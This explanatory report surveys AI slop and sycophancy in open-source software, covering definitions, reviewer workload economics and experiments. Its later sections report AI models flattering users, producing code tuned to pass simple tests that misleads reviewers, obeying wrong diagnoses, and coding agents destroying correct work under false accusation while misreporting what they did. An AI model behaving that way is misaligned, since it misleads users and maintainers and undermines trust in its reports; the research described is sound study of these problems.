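# AI slop and sycophancy in developer communities: evidence on trust, review work and remedies

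## What counts as slop, and what sycophancy is

AI slop is machine-generated material that looks competent, took its sender little effort, and leaves the recipient to check it. People first used the term for strange pictures and filler text on social media. Software developers now also use it for code, bug reports, security reports and documentation. Sycophancy is a tendency of AI models to agree with, flatter or reassure the user at the expense of accuracy. The two problems combine when a model assures someone that weak work is sound, and that person sends it to strangers who then have to check it. Developers disagree about where slop begins, so a project that wants to ban it or a researcher who wants to count it must first define it.

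### How open-source projects check incoming work

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, reuse and propose changes to. Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a website that also hosts discussion about it. Someone who finds a fault or wants a new feature opens an issue, a post on the project's page describing the problem. Someone who wants to solve the problem edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, a formal proposal to bring the edits into the project. Only people with privileged access can accept or refuse a proposal (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*). Developers call these people maintainers, and call acceptance merging.

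Automated tests usually run before anyone reads the change. A careful bug fix also includes a regression test, which fails on the old code and passes on the new. GitHub lets a project block merging until the tests pass and the required reviewers approve. But passing tests are weaker evidence than they used to be. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) point out in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* that AI-generated tests can share the mistaken assumptions of the code they test, so they can pass without proving anything. They want GitHub and similar platforms to run each new regression test on the unfixed code as well, to confirm that it fails.

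The next step is code review, in which a maintainer reads the changed lines, asks questions, and judges whether the change is correct and fits the project's conventions and design. The contributor's reputation and willingness to answer questions also affect the outcome. Reviewers need to know the project well, and in open source they are often volunteers with limited time.

Someone who finds a flaw that an attacker could exploit usually sends the maintainers a private security report, so that they can repair the flaw before others learn of it. The maintainers have to reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, and rate its severity. A proof of concept, which is code that triggers the flaw, makes this much easier. Some projects run a bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report security flaws.

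### How the word reached software

*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces the word "slop" to around 1400 and to Old English words for dung and slime. Merriam-Webster's account starts later, in the 1700s, when the word meant "soft mud". DW reported that by the 1800s people were using it for food waste, as in pig slop, and then for rubbish in general. It became an insult on the anonymous forum 4chan for films and other entertainment that users thought lazy and interchangeable. The earliest use Li and Banks could find there dates from February 2010. Those users later applied the word to images from generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

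Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, did much to popularize the AI sense of "slop". In May 2024 he saw a post predicting that the word would come to mean unwanted AI content, as "spam" had come to mean unwanted email, and he adopted the term in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024). He used language models himself and did not object to the tools, but he thought it rude to share their unreviewed output with other people. He defined slop as material "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it", and gave the example of a Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. On the page where he collects his posts on the subject, he shortens the definition to content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed".

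Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its word of the year in December 2025. Willison (2025), in *2025 Word of the Year*, recalled that it had lost to "brain rot" as Oxford's word of the year for 2024. Merriam-Webster defines slop as low-quality digital content "produced usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence" (Fortune, 2025).

Willison's definition of slop depends on what the sender did, while the Merriam-Webster editors' definition depends on how good the content is and how much of it there is, so a reader can apply theirs without knowing anything about the sender. The "unrequested" half of Willison's definition also fits open source badly. Projects invite contributions from anyone, so strangers' pull requests are often literally unrequested, including good ones. The other half, whether the sender reviewed the work first, still distinguishes one submission from another.

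### Three properties of typical slop

Software researchers have borrowed their account of slop from a paper about culture. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubted that anyone could define slop precisely, and instead described a family resemblance, a set of features that typical cases share.

The first feature is superficial competence. The material has a polish that would normally take skill, but it has little substance. For example, if a program fails because two of its parts sometimes run in the wrong order, a generated fix may insert a short delay, which usually hides the failure but leaves its cause in place. Baltes and colleagues list this trick, along with tests rewritten to accept broken behaviour. They also quote a developer whose AI tool invented external services and then wrote stand-ins for them, producing a coherent integration with services that did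 not exist.

The second feature is asymmetric effort, meaning that the output took far less work than a person would have needed without AI. Kommers and colleagues allow for some labour, such as trying several prompts to get a particular effect. The third is mass producibility. People can make any amount of the material and spread it through channels built for mass distribution.

That last feature needs some adjustment for code. Kommers and colleagues were thinking mainly of media with large audiences, whereas a pull request may have one or two readers. For pull requests, "mass" describes how many are sent. The open-source developer Will McGugan (2026) found in *AI_POLICY.md* that slop pull requests tended to arrive in batches, from people who had sent dozens or even hundreds to other projects.

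Only superficial competence does much to distinguish one AI-written submission from another, because almost anything a model writes, including good work, takes little effort to make and is easy to produce in bulk. Kommers and colleagues also partly defended slop, arguing that it meets a demand for niche content that people could not otherwise afford to make. They compared it with kitsch, which critics once dismissed and later took seriously. The defence is weak in code review, where reviewers must read submissions they have no particular wish to read.

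Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) use these three features in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* to distinguish slop from related problems. Spam serves a commercial or criminal interest, whereas slop can come from someone who sincerely wants to help. Willison proposed "slom" for AI-generated spam, where the two overlap. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a model, such as a reference to a function that does not exist. Slop can be free of hallucinations and still waste its reader's time. "Workslop" refers to AI-generated office work that lowers productivity.

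Ordinary bad code usually lacks the polish of slop, and its author usually spent some time on it. The difference in time spent is hard to judge in practice. Raskin and colleagues studied pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, and they acknowledge that some may have been poor work by inexperienced contributors.

### The dispute over the boundary

McGugan defines slop as work that AI generated "with very little involvement by the human operator". He does not count all AI-written code as slop, and thinks a blanket ban would be counterproductive. His own rules follow from this definition, since each requires a person to do something before he receives the code. He accepts AI-generated pull requests if the contributor fills in the project's template, names the AI agent used, and links to an issue or discussion where he has already approved a solution. *We Permit the Use of AI, but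 [...]* (2026), a study of AI policies in popular projects, similarly refers to AI "used massively and with little supervision".

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks. He judges slop by its content. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says the word implies material that is "wrong, misleading or otherwise bad". He was answering people who had told him to ignore AI-written vulnerability reports. When he wrote in October 2026, the invented reports that had once plagued curl were practically gone. The reports that replaced them were far too wordy but typically correct, so he declined to call them slop. Ignoring a real vulnerability because a machine found it would leave curl's users exposed.

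Baltes and colleagues disagree with him directly in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*. They accept that the new reports identify real problems, but they consider the verbosity slop because it adds to the reviewer's work without helping the reviewer assess the finding.

Other developers have made the same complaint about padding. In July 2026 Willison (2026) reposted a statement by the engineer Kenton Varda, who had stopped his team from using AI to write descriptions of their code changes. The descriptions repeated details he could see in the code and left out the broader explanation he needed to understand it. Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, described a worse problem in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted that May. He said that issues filed against the coding agent Pi contained guesses about causes, stated with full confidence and wrong more often than not. He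 wanted only what the person had seen: the command, the expected result, the actual result and the exact error. A report with wrong guesses may well also contain a true observation. In that case only part of the report is slop, which fits Baltes and colleagues' view better than Stenberg's.

The broadest definition of slop covers anything made with AI. Stenberg attributes this usage to people who oppose the technology on ethical grounds, and some maintainers come close to it. Raskin and colleagues read 1,779 pull requests from popular GitHub projects whose titles or labels marked them as slop, and sorted the reasons maintainers gave. Many were concrete, such as code that did not build, a wrong fix, or a breach of the project's AI policy. In 117 cases, however, the only reason given was that the work looked AI-generated, and in nine the maintainer objected to AI contributions on principle.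 The most common outcome was that the maintainer gave no reason, which Raskin and colleagues think may reflect fatigue. Readers can therefore infer little from the label alone about which definition a maintainer had in mind.

Li and Banks build this instability into their definition. They analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments, mostly about AI images and videos, and concluded that slop is "audience-contested", meaning that part of what makes something slop is that its audience disputes its worth. This describes well how people use the word, but it doesn't give maintainers a rule to apply.

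The choice of definition can completely change how many reports count as slop. Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the preceding few months and that every one had involved AI to some extent. All of them were slop under the broadest definition, but almost none were under his own.

The definitions also differ in what a maintainer has to know to apply them. Maintainers can rarely see how much effort a contributor made, so applying McGugan's test means relying on proxies, such as whether the contributor completed a template or answered a question. They can apply Stenberg's test only after reviewing the submission, so it doesn't save them any review work. Length is visible immediately, but a report may be long for good reason. To judge whether a submission came from AI, maintainers have to rely on disclosure or guess from its style.

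### How far readers agree

The best measurement of whether people recognise slop consistently comes from prose. For Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, the first step was to ask 19 people with backgrounds in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology and philosophy what makes a text slop. From the answers they built a list of seven faults:

- low density, meaning little content for the length
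- irrelevance to the task
- factual error
- bias
- poor structure, including repetition and formulaic patterns
- incoherence
- unsuitable tone, which takes in wordiness and unnatural phrasing

The researchers tried the list out with five professional copy-editors and kept three of them for the main study. The texts were news articles, some by people and some by AI models, and short AI-written answers to search queries. For each text, an editor said whether it seemed to be slop, then highlighted the words that showed any of the seven faults. All three editors judged the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could compare their judgments.

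The editors largely agreed on which passages had problems. Depending on the pair, between 64% and 80% of one editor's highlighted passages overlapped with another's. But they hardly agreed on whether a text as a whole was slop. Shaib and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The three pairs scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is much rarer than the other, and the editors called only about 36% of articles slop. A second statistic that allows for this still showed poor agreement, between 0.07 and 0.21.

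Still, the more passages the editors marked in a text, the more likely they were to call it slop, with a correlation of 0.63. All seven faults predicted the label, with irrelevance the strongest predictor, followed by low density and unsuitable tone. Style, relevance, density and bias mattered in news articles, while factual error and poor structure mattered in the short answers. The editors agreed well on factual error, but irrelevance and tone were among the faults they agreed on least. Since those two were also among the strongest predictors of the label, this may partly explain why the overall verdicts diverged.

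Shaib and colleagues gave three AI models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, the same guide the editors had used. The models called 3% to 8% of the texts slop, while the editors called about 35% slop. The models' agreement with the editors was close to chance, though newer models may do better.

None of these texts was code or a bug report, and three editors are a small panel, so the figures do not apply directly to software. Still, the pattern resembles the argument about curl. Stenberg agrees with Baltes and colleagues that the reports are too long and repetitive, but they disagree about whether that is enough to call them slop.

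### Sycophancy

Sycophancy describes how a model behaves towards its user, regardless of what happens to the output later. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues a popular definition of sycophancy as a model's tendency to favour answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a wider definition, under which a sycophantic answer affirms the user's beliefs, preferences or self-image instead of offering independent judgement or needed correction, even if it contains no factual error. Politeness, warmth and genuine agreement do not count. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) created a deliberately extreme coding example, in which users had to find planted errors in a program with help from an AI tutor instructed to affirm their beliefs, even flawed ones, and never to correct them. If a user blamed poor results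 on too short a training run when the real fault was a mislabelled column of data, such a tutor would agree and write the code for a longer run. Coding agents, the AI systems that write and test code over many steps, can show a related fault without flattery. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) calls it over-compliance: the agent keeps modifying code when no change is warranted, and each edit looks plausible by itself.

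### Three submissions under each definition

Three invented cases show where the definitions part.

In the first, someone asks a model to find a vulnerability in a project and forwards its report without reading it. The report describes a memory error in a function that the project does not contain.

In the second, a model correctly reports that a program's help text gives the wrong default value for a setting. The error is trivial, but the model writes 400 lines about it, and the sender passes them on without reading or editing them.

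In the third, a contributor picks an issue for which a maintainer has already approved a solution. A coding agent writes the fix. The contributor reads every changed line, names the agent, and includes a regression test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

| Definition of slop | Fabricated bug report | Correct 400-line report | Well-tested AI-written fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison: unrequested and unreviewed | Slop | Slop | Not slop |
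| Merriam-Webster: low quality, usually in quantity | Slop | Arguable | Not slop |
| Kommers and colleagues: three typical features | Slop | Close to typical | Not typical |
| McGugan: very little human involvement | Slop | Slop | Not slop |
| Stenberg: wrong, misleading or otherwise bad | Slop | Not slop | Not slop |
| Baltes and colleagues: also counts needless length | Slop | Slop, for its length | Not slop |
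| Broadest usage: anything made with AI | Slop | Slop | Slop |

Small changes to the 400-line report would change where it falls in the table. If the sender had spent an hour confirming the error and left only the writing to the model, McGugan would have less reason to call it slop, but Baltes and colleagues would have the same objection. If the report had presented the wrong help text as a critical vulnerability, Stenberg could fairly call it misleading. He notes that AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, and that human reporters are too.

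The well-tested fix has two of the three features of slop that Kommers and colleagues describe, because it took little effort to make and the agent could produce many more like it. It lacks the third feature, a gap between polish and substance.

The fabricated report is slop under every definition, but sycophancy complicates even this case. Suppose the sender spent three evenings questioning a model that confirmed each suspicion, then carefully wrote up the imaginary flaw. The report is just as false, and a maintainer may need longer to discover this. Stenberg would still call it slop. It no longer qualifies under McGugan's definition, because the sender was heavily involved. The answer is unclear under Willison's, because the sender did review the work, but with help from a model that kept agreeing.

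## Economic arguments about cheap generation and costly review

An AI model can write a patch in minutes, but someone who knows the project still has to check it. Baltes and colleagues treat this as an externality, the economists' term for a burden that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. The contributor benefits from fast generation at the expense of the reviewer's time. If the reviewer misses a fault, a maintainer may later have to spend time tracing it.

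### The overgrazed pasture

Baltes and colleagues compare AI slop in software development to the tragedy of the commons, which Garrett Hardin described in 1968. Each herder on a shared pasture keeps all the profit from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so the herders keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. In software, the scarce resource is mainly reviewers' time and expertise. One team in the online discussions the researchers studied had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. The researchers chose discussions in which people used the phrase "AI slop", so such cases illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

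The comparison fits reviewer time well, because an hour spent on one submission can't be spent on another, and a contributor who submits less only leaves more of that time for other contributors. Since copying a program doesn't leave less of it for everyone else, the comparison is a poor fit for the code itself.

Hardin's commons is also a poor fit because maintainers can refuse contributions, whereas nobody can shut out his herders. An open-source licence lets people copy and change the code but does not oblige the project to read their changes. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) points out that some projects have long left the coding to a small group. Coding agents make this arrangement more attractive, since maintainers can produce more code themselves and depend less on outsiders.

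*You can contribute if you* (2026), a study of AI contribution policies, warns that aggressive filtering may discourage people who would have become regular contributors. Security reports are even harder to refuse, because one of them may describe a real vulnerability.

The software case is also worse because Hardin's herders depend on the pasture they are ruining, while someone who sends patches to dozens of projects may use none of them and loses little if their reviewers give up. This is closer to pollution than to overgrazing, and appeals to the sender's long-term interest are unlikely to help. Baltes and colleagues look for a remedy in the work of Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that protected shared resources by making their own rules.

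### What a patch used to show

A plausible patch once gave reviewers evidence that its contributor knew the project, because writing one required finding the right files, understanding the surrounding code and following the project's conventions. People who knew the project could do this with far less effort than people who did not. Economists, following Michael Spence's 1973 work, call this a costly signal, which is informative because people who have the quality in question can produce it more easily. A language model removes most of that difference in effort, so a stranger's patch can look much like a regular contributor's.

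The best measurement of such a breakdown comes from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a bid. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long each worker had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to value tailored proposals, because they took effort and effort predicted successful work. Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would complete the job.

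Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signal. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The employers lost little because lower wages made up for weaker workers, but maintainers have no similar compensation when they pick the wrong patch to review.

Reviewers can look for other signals. The practitioners surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) gave most weight to how a newcomer behaved in the current review: a focused change, a project-specific explanation, evidence of testing, and professional replies to comments. They gave less weight to the reputation shown on a profile. But a model can also write explanations and replies, so these signals may become easy to produce.

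### Rewards for volume

Many of the rewards for contributing depend on the number of contributions. GitHub displays each user's daily contributions on a graph and shows contributors' pictures on project pages, and recruiters look at both. In June 2026 a maintainer described the effect on his project in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026). An account with almost no activity since late 2018 had sent three pull requests, written with Claude, that corrected spelling and grammar in code comments. The corrections were right and harmless, but Neil closed all three without comment because he thought they helped the contributor's profile and not the project. He suspected the same motive behind some security reports, since the public record of a vulnerability (a CVE) traditionally credits whoever reported it.

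Bug bounties add a financial incentive to submit AI-generated reports. Someone who has a model write a report loses very little if it is rejected, so even a small chance of payment can make it worth sending. Inside companies, Baltes and colleagues found developers complaining of orders to use AI whether or not it suited the task. They also note that rewarding developers for more pull requests gives no credit to the people who review them.

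Easier code generation does not lead every developer to produce more code. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, studied the open-source projects of US public companies and found that junior developers created more valuable projects after GitHub launched its Copilot assistant. Ye argues that routine coding had stopped showing ability, so juniors with careers to build turned to more creative work.

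### When a review pays for itself

*You can contribute if you* models review time as an investment under uncertainty. The maintainer finds out whether a submission was worth reviewing only after spending the time.

In an example with invented numbers, a review takes 45 minutes, a useful patch saves the maintainers 240 minutes of their own work, and a useless one saves nothing. If *p* is the share of submissions that are useful, the average gain from a review is 240*p* − 45 minutes. Reviewing saves time on average only if *p* is above 45/240, or 18.75%.

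| Share useful | Average time saved | Review time | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96 minutes | 45 minutes | +51 minutes |
| 18.75% | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 0 |
| 10% | 24 minutes | 45 minutes | −21 minutes |

The result depends on how much time a useful patch saves. A patch saves the 240 minutes only if a maintainer would otherwise have written it. If a correct patch saves just 30 minutes, as a minor cleanup might, a 45-minute review loses time even when every submission is correct.

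A quick first look can turn the loss in the 10% case into a gain, provided that bad submissions are easy to spot. In *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, Sam Saffron, who works on the forum software Discourse, recommends a time limit on the first look at any large change. Suppose that look takes five minutes and never rejects a useful patch. If it catches four in five of the useless ones, the average result per submission changes from a loss of 21 minutes to a gain of about 6. If it catches only half because the rest look polished, the team still loses about 6 minutes per submission.

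Even worthwhile submissions can overwhelm a team whose hours are fixed. Suppose 60 submissions arrive each week in the 40% case. Checking them all would take 45 hours. A team with 20 hours for review can check about 27, so the backlog grows by about 33 a week. After 12 weeks, 400 submissions are waiting, of which about 160 are useful. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output, states the general rule that the backlog grows without bound when the average load exceeds a fixed capacity. If submissions keep multiplying, the share the team can review must shrink towards zero.

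In principle the team could spend the time it saves on reviewing. The 27 weekly reviews would free about 43 hours, more than enough to clear the queue. But the people who save time may not be reviewers, or may be volunteers who would rather spend the evening on something else.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a similar imbalance at a company with a target of doubling output. Developers produced more, but the median reviewer still commented in only about three reviews a month, and changes took longer from start to finish.

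### Koren and colleagues' model

In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, economist Miklós Koren of Central European University and colleagues (2026) start from a different worry, that maintainers will lose contact with their users. By "vibe coding" they mean letting an AI agent build software by selecting and combining open-source packages. The user often never reads the documentation, reports a bug or otherwise interacts with the maintainers.

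In their model, developers pay to build a package before they know how good it will be. A few packages turn out far better than the rest, and better ones attract more users. Releasing a package has a further fixed cost, so developers then release it only if the number of users, multiplied by the reward per user, covers that cost. Released packages also make new ones cheaper to build, because developers build on existing software.

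Users either work with a package directly or leave it to an AI agent. Let *v* be the share who choose the agent. The key assumption is that only direct users bring the developer any reward, for example by discovering a paid product, offering consulting work or adding to the developer's reputation. The average reward per user therefore falls to 1 − *v* times its old level.

In the short run, developers use AI but their users still deal with packages directly. Building packages becomes cheaper, more developers enter and average quality rises. The number of released packages stays the same because stronger competition for users raises the standard a package has to meet. A growing share of projects is therefore never released, and Koren and colleagues link these unreleased projects to complaints about AI slop.

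In the long run users switch to agents too, and the loss of reward outweighs the saving in cost. Koren and colleagues consider a case where agents handle 70% of use. AI then makes development about 12% cheaper, so the reward per user could fall by about 11% before fewer developers entered. Under the model's assumption, it falls by 70%. With the same values, their formulas imply 70% fewer released packages and about 5% lower average quality. Users end up about 36% worse off, even after counting what they gain from AI, mostly because they have fewer packages to choose from.

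The decline in this example could be avoided if people who use packages through agents brought in at least 84% as much income as direct users, or if at least 84% of developers' income came from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, much as Spotify pays musicians.

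The model does not include review work. Its prediction would be the same even if every AI-written patch were perfect, so it neither supports nor undermines the argument about reviewer capacity. A project could receive fewer reports from real users and more patches from strangers at the same time.

### Objections to the model

A blog post titled *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?* disputes the assumption about rewards. It argues that most maintainers earn nothing, and that the rest are paid through sponsorship, support contracts or grants, which have little to do with whether a user read the documentation. Koren and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by counting recognition and job opportunities as rewards, and the blog post concedes that maintainers are losing recognition. They also allow for income that doesn't depend on use, but judge that in many parts of open source it falls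 well short of 84%. So the disagreement is largely about a number that nobody has measured well. The model doesn't cover developers who publish a tool they wrote for themselves and expect nothing back.

The numerical results also depend on an estimate of how readily users swap one package for another, which Koren and colleagues took from a study of video games. They think packages are harder to swap than games, which would make the loss to users larger under their formulas.

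The evidence so far concerns the early steps of the argument. According to a press article quoted in the forum thread *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, Koren's group found that packages AI models often recommended gained many downloads without a matching rise in engagement. This supports the claim that use and engagement are diverging, but it doesn't show that developers are giving up as a result. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, found that people began creating much more public software around early 2025, which fits the model's short-run prediction. They treat the long-run decline as a theoretical prediction and recommend tracking whether people keep using and maintaining projects instead of only counting new ones.

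### Whether AI can make review cheap too

Better models' output may need less checking, and AI reviewers may do much of the checking that remains. This would reduce the total human review work only if review time per submission falls faster than the number of submissions rises. If review in the invented example took 15 minutes instead of 45, the break-even share would fall to 6.25%, and the same 20 hours would cover 80 submissions a week instead of 27. The queue would return if more than 80 arrived each week.

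Baltes and colleagues doubt that AI reviewers will ease the review burden. Someone has to verify an AI reviewer's comments, which can take longer than reviewing the change unaided, and a tool that checks AI-written code may repeat the mistakes of the tool that wrote it. Contributors can also run the same checker before they submit. Maintainers would then receive mostly work that already passes it, so they would learn little from running it again.

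In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests before a human decides whether to merge them. They compared 689 maintainers who began using it in 2025 or early 2026 with others who had not. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and left about 14% more comments on each. Submissions from human accounts jumped in the first month and later fell below those of the comparison group, while submissions from bots kept rising. Human pull requests that Copilot had reviewed merged slightly faster than pull requests it had not reviewed, while bot pull requests it had reviewed merged more slowly.

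Xu and colleagues conclude that the tool makes the burden worse. But they counted pull requests and comments, not hours, so a maintainer who reviews 10% more may be overworked or may simply be getting more done with help. Most of the bots were older, rule-based programs that make routine changes, so the results for bots are weak evidence about coding agents.

Evidence from later stages of software production favours the sceptics. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools. Using all three raised the number of commits, the small units in which developers record changes, by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still need people, such as review. They estimate that AI output is a poor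 substitute for human effort at those stages, so even unlimited code generation would raise final output by a limited amount. They also say that future models could ease this limit by writing code that needs less review or by taking over more of the later work.

The company with the doubling target eventually took that second route and began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Waiting times for many of those changes fell. AI-written changes merged at the same rate as others, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cautions that merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become lenient or automatic. Baltes and colleagues would let a tool act alone, for example to close duplicate reports, only after a project has measured the tool's error rate and found it acceptable.

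## Experiments on sycophancy and false confidence in AI-written code

Maintainers would have less to review if contributors caught more of their own mistakes first. Asking an AI model whether a patch is sound helps a contributor only if the model will reject a bad one. Researchers have often measured how readily models agree with people who are wrong, but it is harder to find out what those people do next.

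### How training on approval can reward agreement

Companies commonly train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The company trains a preference model to predict these choices, then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people sometimes choose an answer because it agrees with them, the preference model scores answers higher for agreeing. The assistant can then raise its score by agreeing, even when this makes the answer less accurate.

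Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all of them now long out of date. They ran four tests:

- The assistants commented on arguments, poems and maths solutions. Their comments were more positive when users said they liked or had written the text, and more negative when users said they disliked it.
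- Users challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and assistants sometimes went on to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.
- Users suggested a wrong answer while stressing that they were unsure. This cut accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected and GPT-4 the least.
- Users attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

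Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in an Anthropic dataset of 15,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers selected answers more aggressively for a high score from Claude 2's preference model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

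Researchers still disagree about how much human feedback contributes to sycophancy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that collecting more human comparisons of answers can't solve the problem, because asking which answer is better never separates a better answer from a more agreeable one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found a weaker effect. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and unable to separate the possible causes.

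The best-known real case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

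OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. OpenAI's account is valuable because the company could see its own training process, but it did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

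### Code that survives a quick check

Training on approval can also produce wrong code that is harder to recognise as wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a small coding model and difficult programming problems. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a preference model, so they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

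Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write their own tests. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after it. Their overall approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed.

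The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The later programs had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, so students relied on tests instead of reading the code, and wrong programs could pass every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

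The experiment used ten students and a model that is now very old. It did not measure sycophancy in the strict sense, because the students had stated no belief for the model to agree with. But it shows how training could produce the superficial competence that Kommers and colleagues consider typical of slop.

### Models given a wrong diagnosis

Programmers often tell a model what they think is wrong with their code. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (*Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, 2026) gave five models 538 faulty Python programs, each with a short diagnosis. In one condition the diagnosis was correct. In the other it wrongly attributed the fault to a working part of the program, in the tone of a confident senior developer, and included instructions on what to change.

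| Model | Solved with correct diagnosis | Solved with wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 518 | 459 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 485 | 323 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 484 | 353 |
| GLM-5 | 466 | 302 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 397 | 313 |

The difference between the columns overstates the harm of a wrong diagnosis, because a correct diagnosis also helps. A fairer comparison is with no diagnosis, and the three open-weight models (Kimi, GLM and Qwen) did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none. When Jaiswal and colleagues separately asked the models whether the wrong diagnoses identified the real fault, the models usually answered no, even though they had failed more often when writing code with those diagnoses.

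This may be obedience more than flattery, since the user had ordered a specific change. The models also did little or no reasoning before answering. Jaiswal and colleagues report that more reasoning did not help, but they capped the length of each response, and most models reached the cap before producing any code. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that such limits can distort measurements of sycophancy. When models could finish reasoning, a user's challenge led them to correct wrong answers more often than to abandon right ones.

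### Agents accused of mistakes they did not make

Coding agents can do more damage than chatbots when they give in, because they edit files. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built 365 tasks in which an agent had done its work correctly and then received a false accusation. The project files contained evidence supporting the work, but the agent could not access the facts that would settle the matter, such as those on another company's dashboard. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

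In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's approved security certificate for a fault. The agent had no replacement, so removing the certificate would shut down secure connections to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this but removed the certificate anyway. Three other models kept it and requested a check by the provider.

Across 14 models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2%. What agents wrote did not reliably reflect what they did. Opus 5 accepted the blame in only 8.7% of runs, less than half as often as it caused damage. The rate of damage also varied with the surrounding software. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, a rival tool.

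Mao and colleagues also tried a rule on two of the more vulnerable models that required the agent to present new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work. The share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%.

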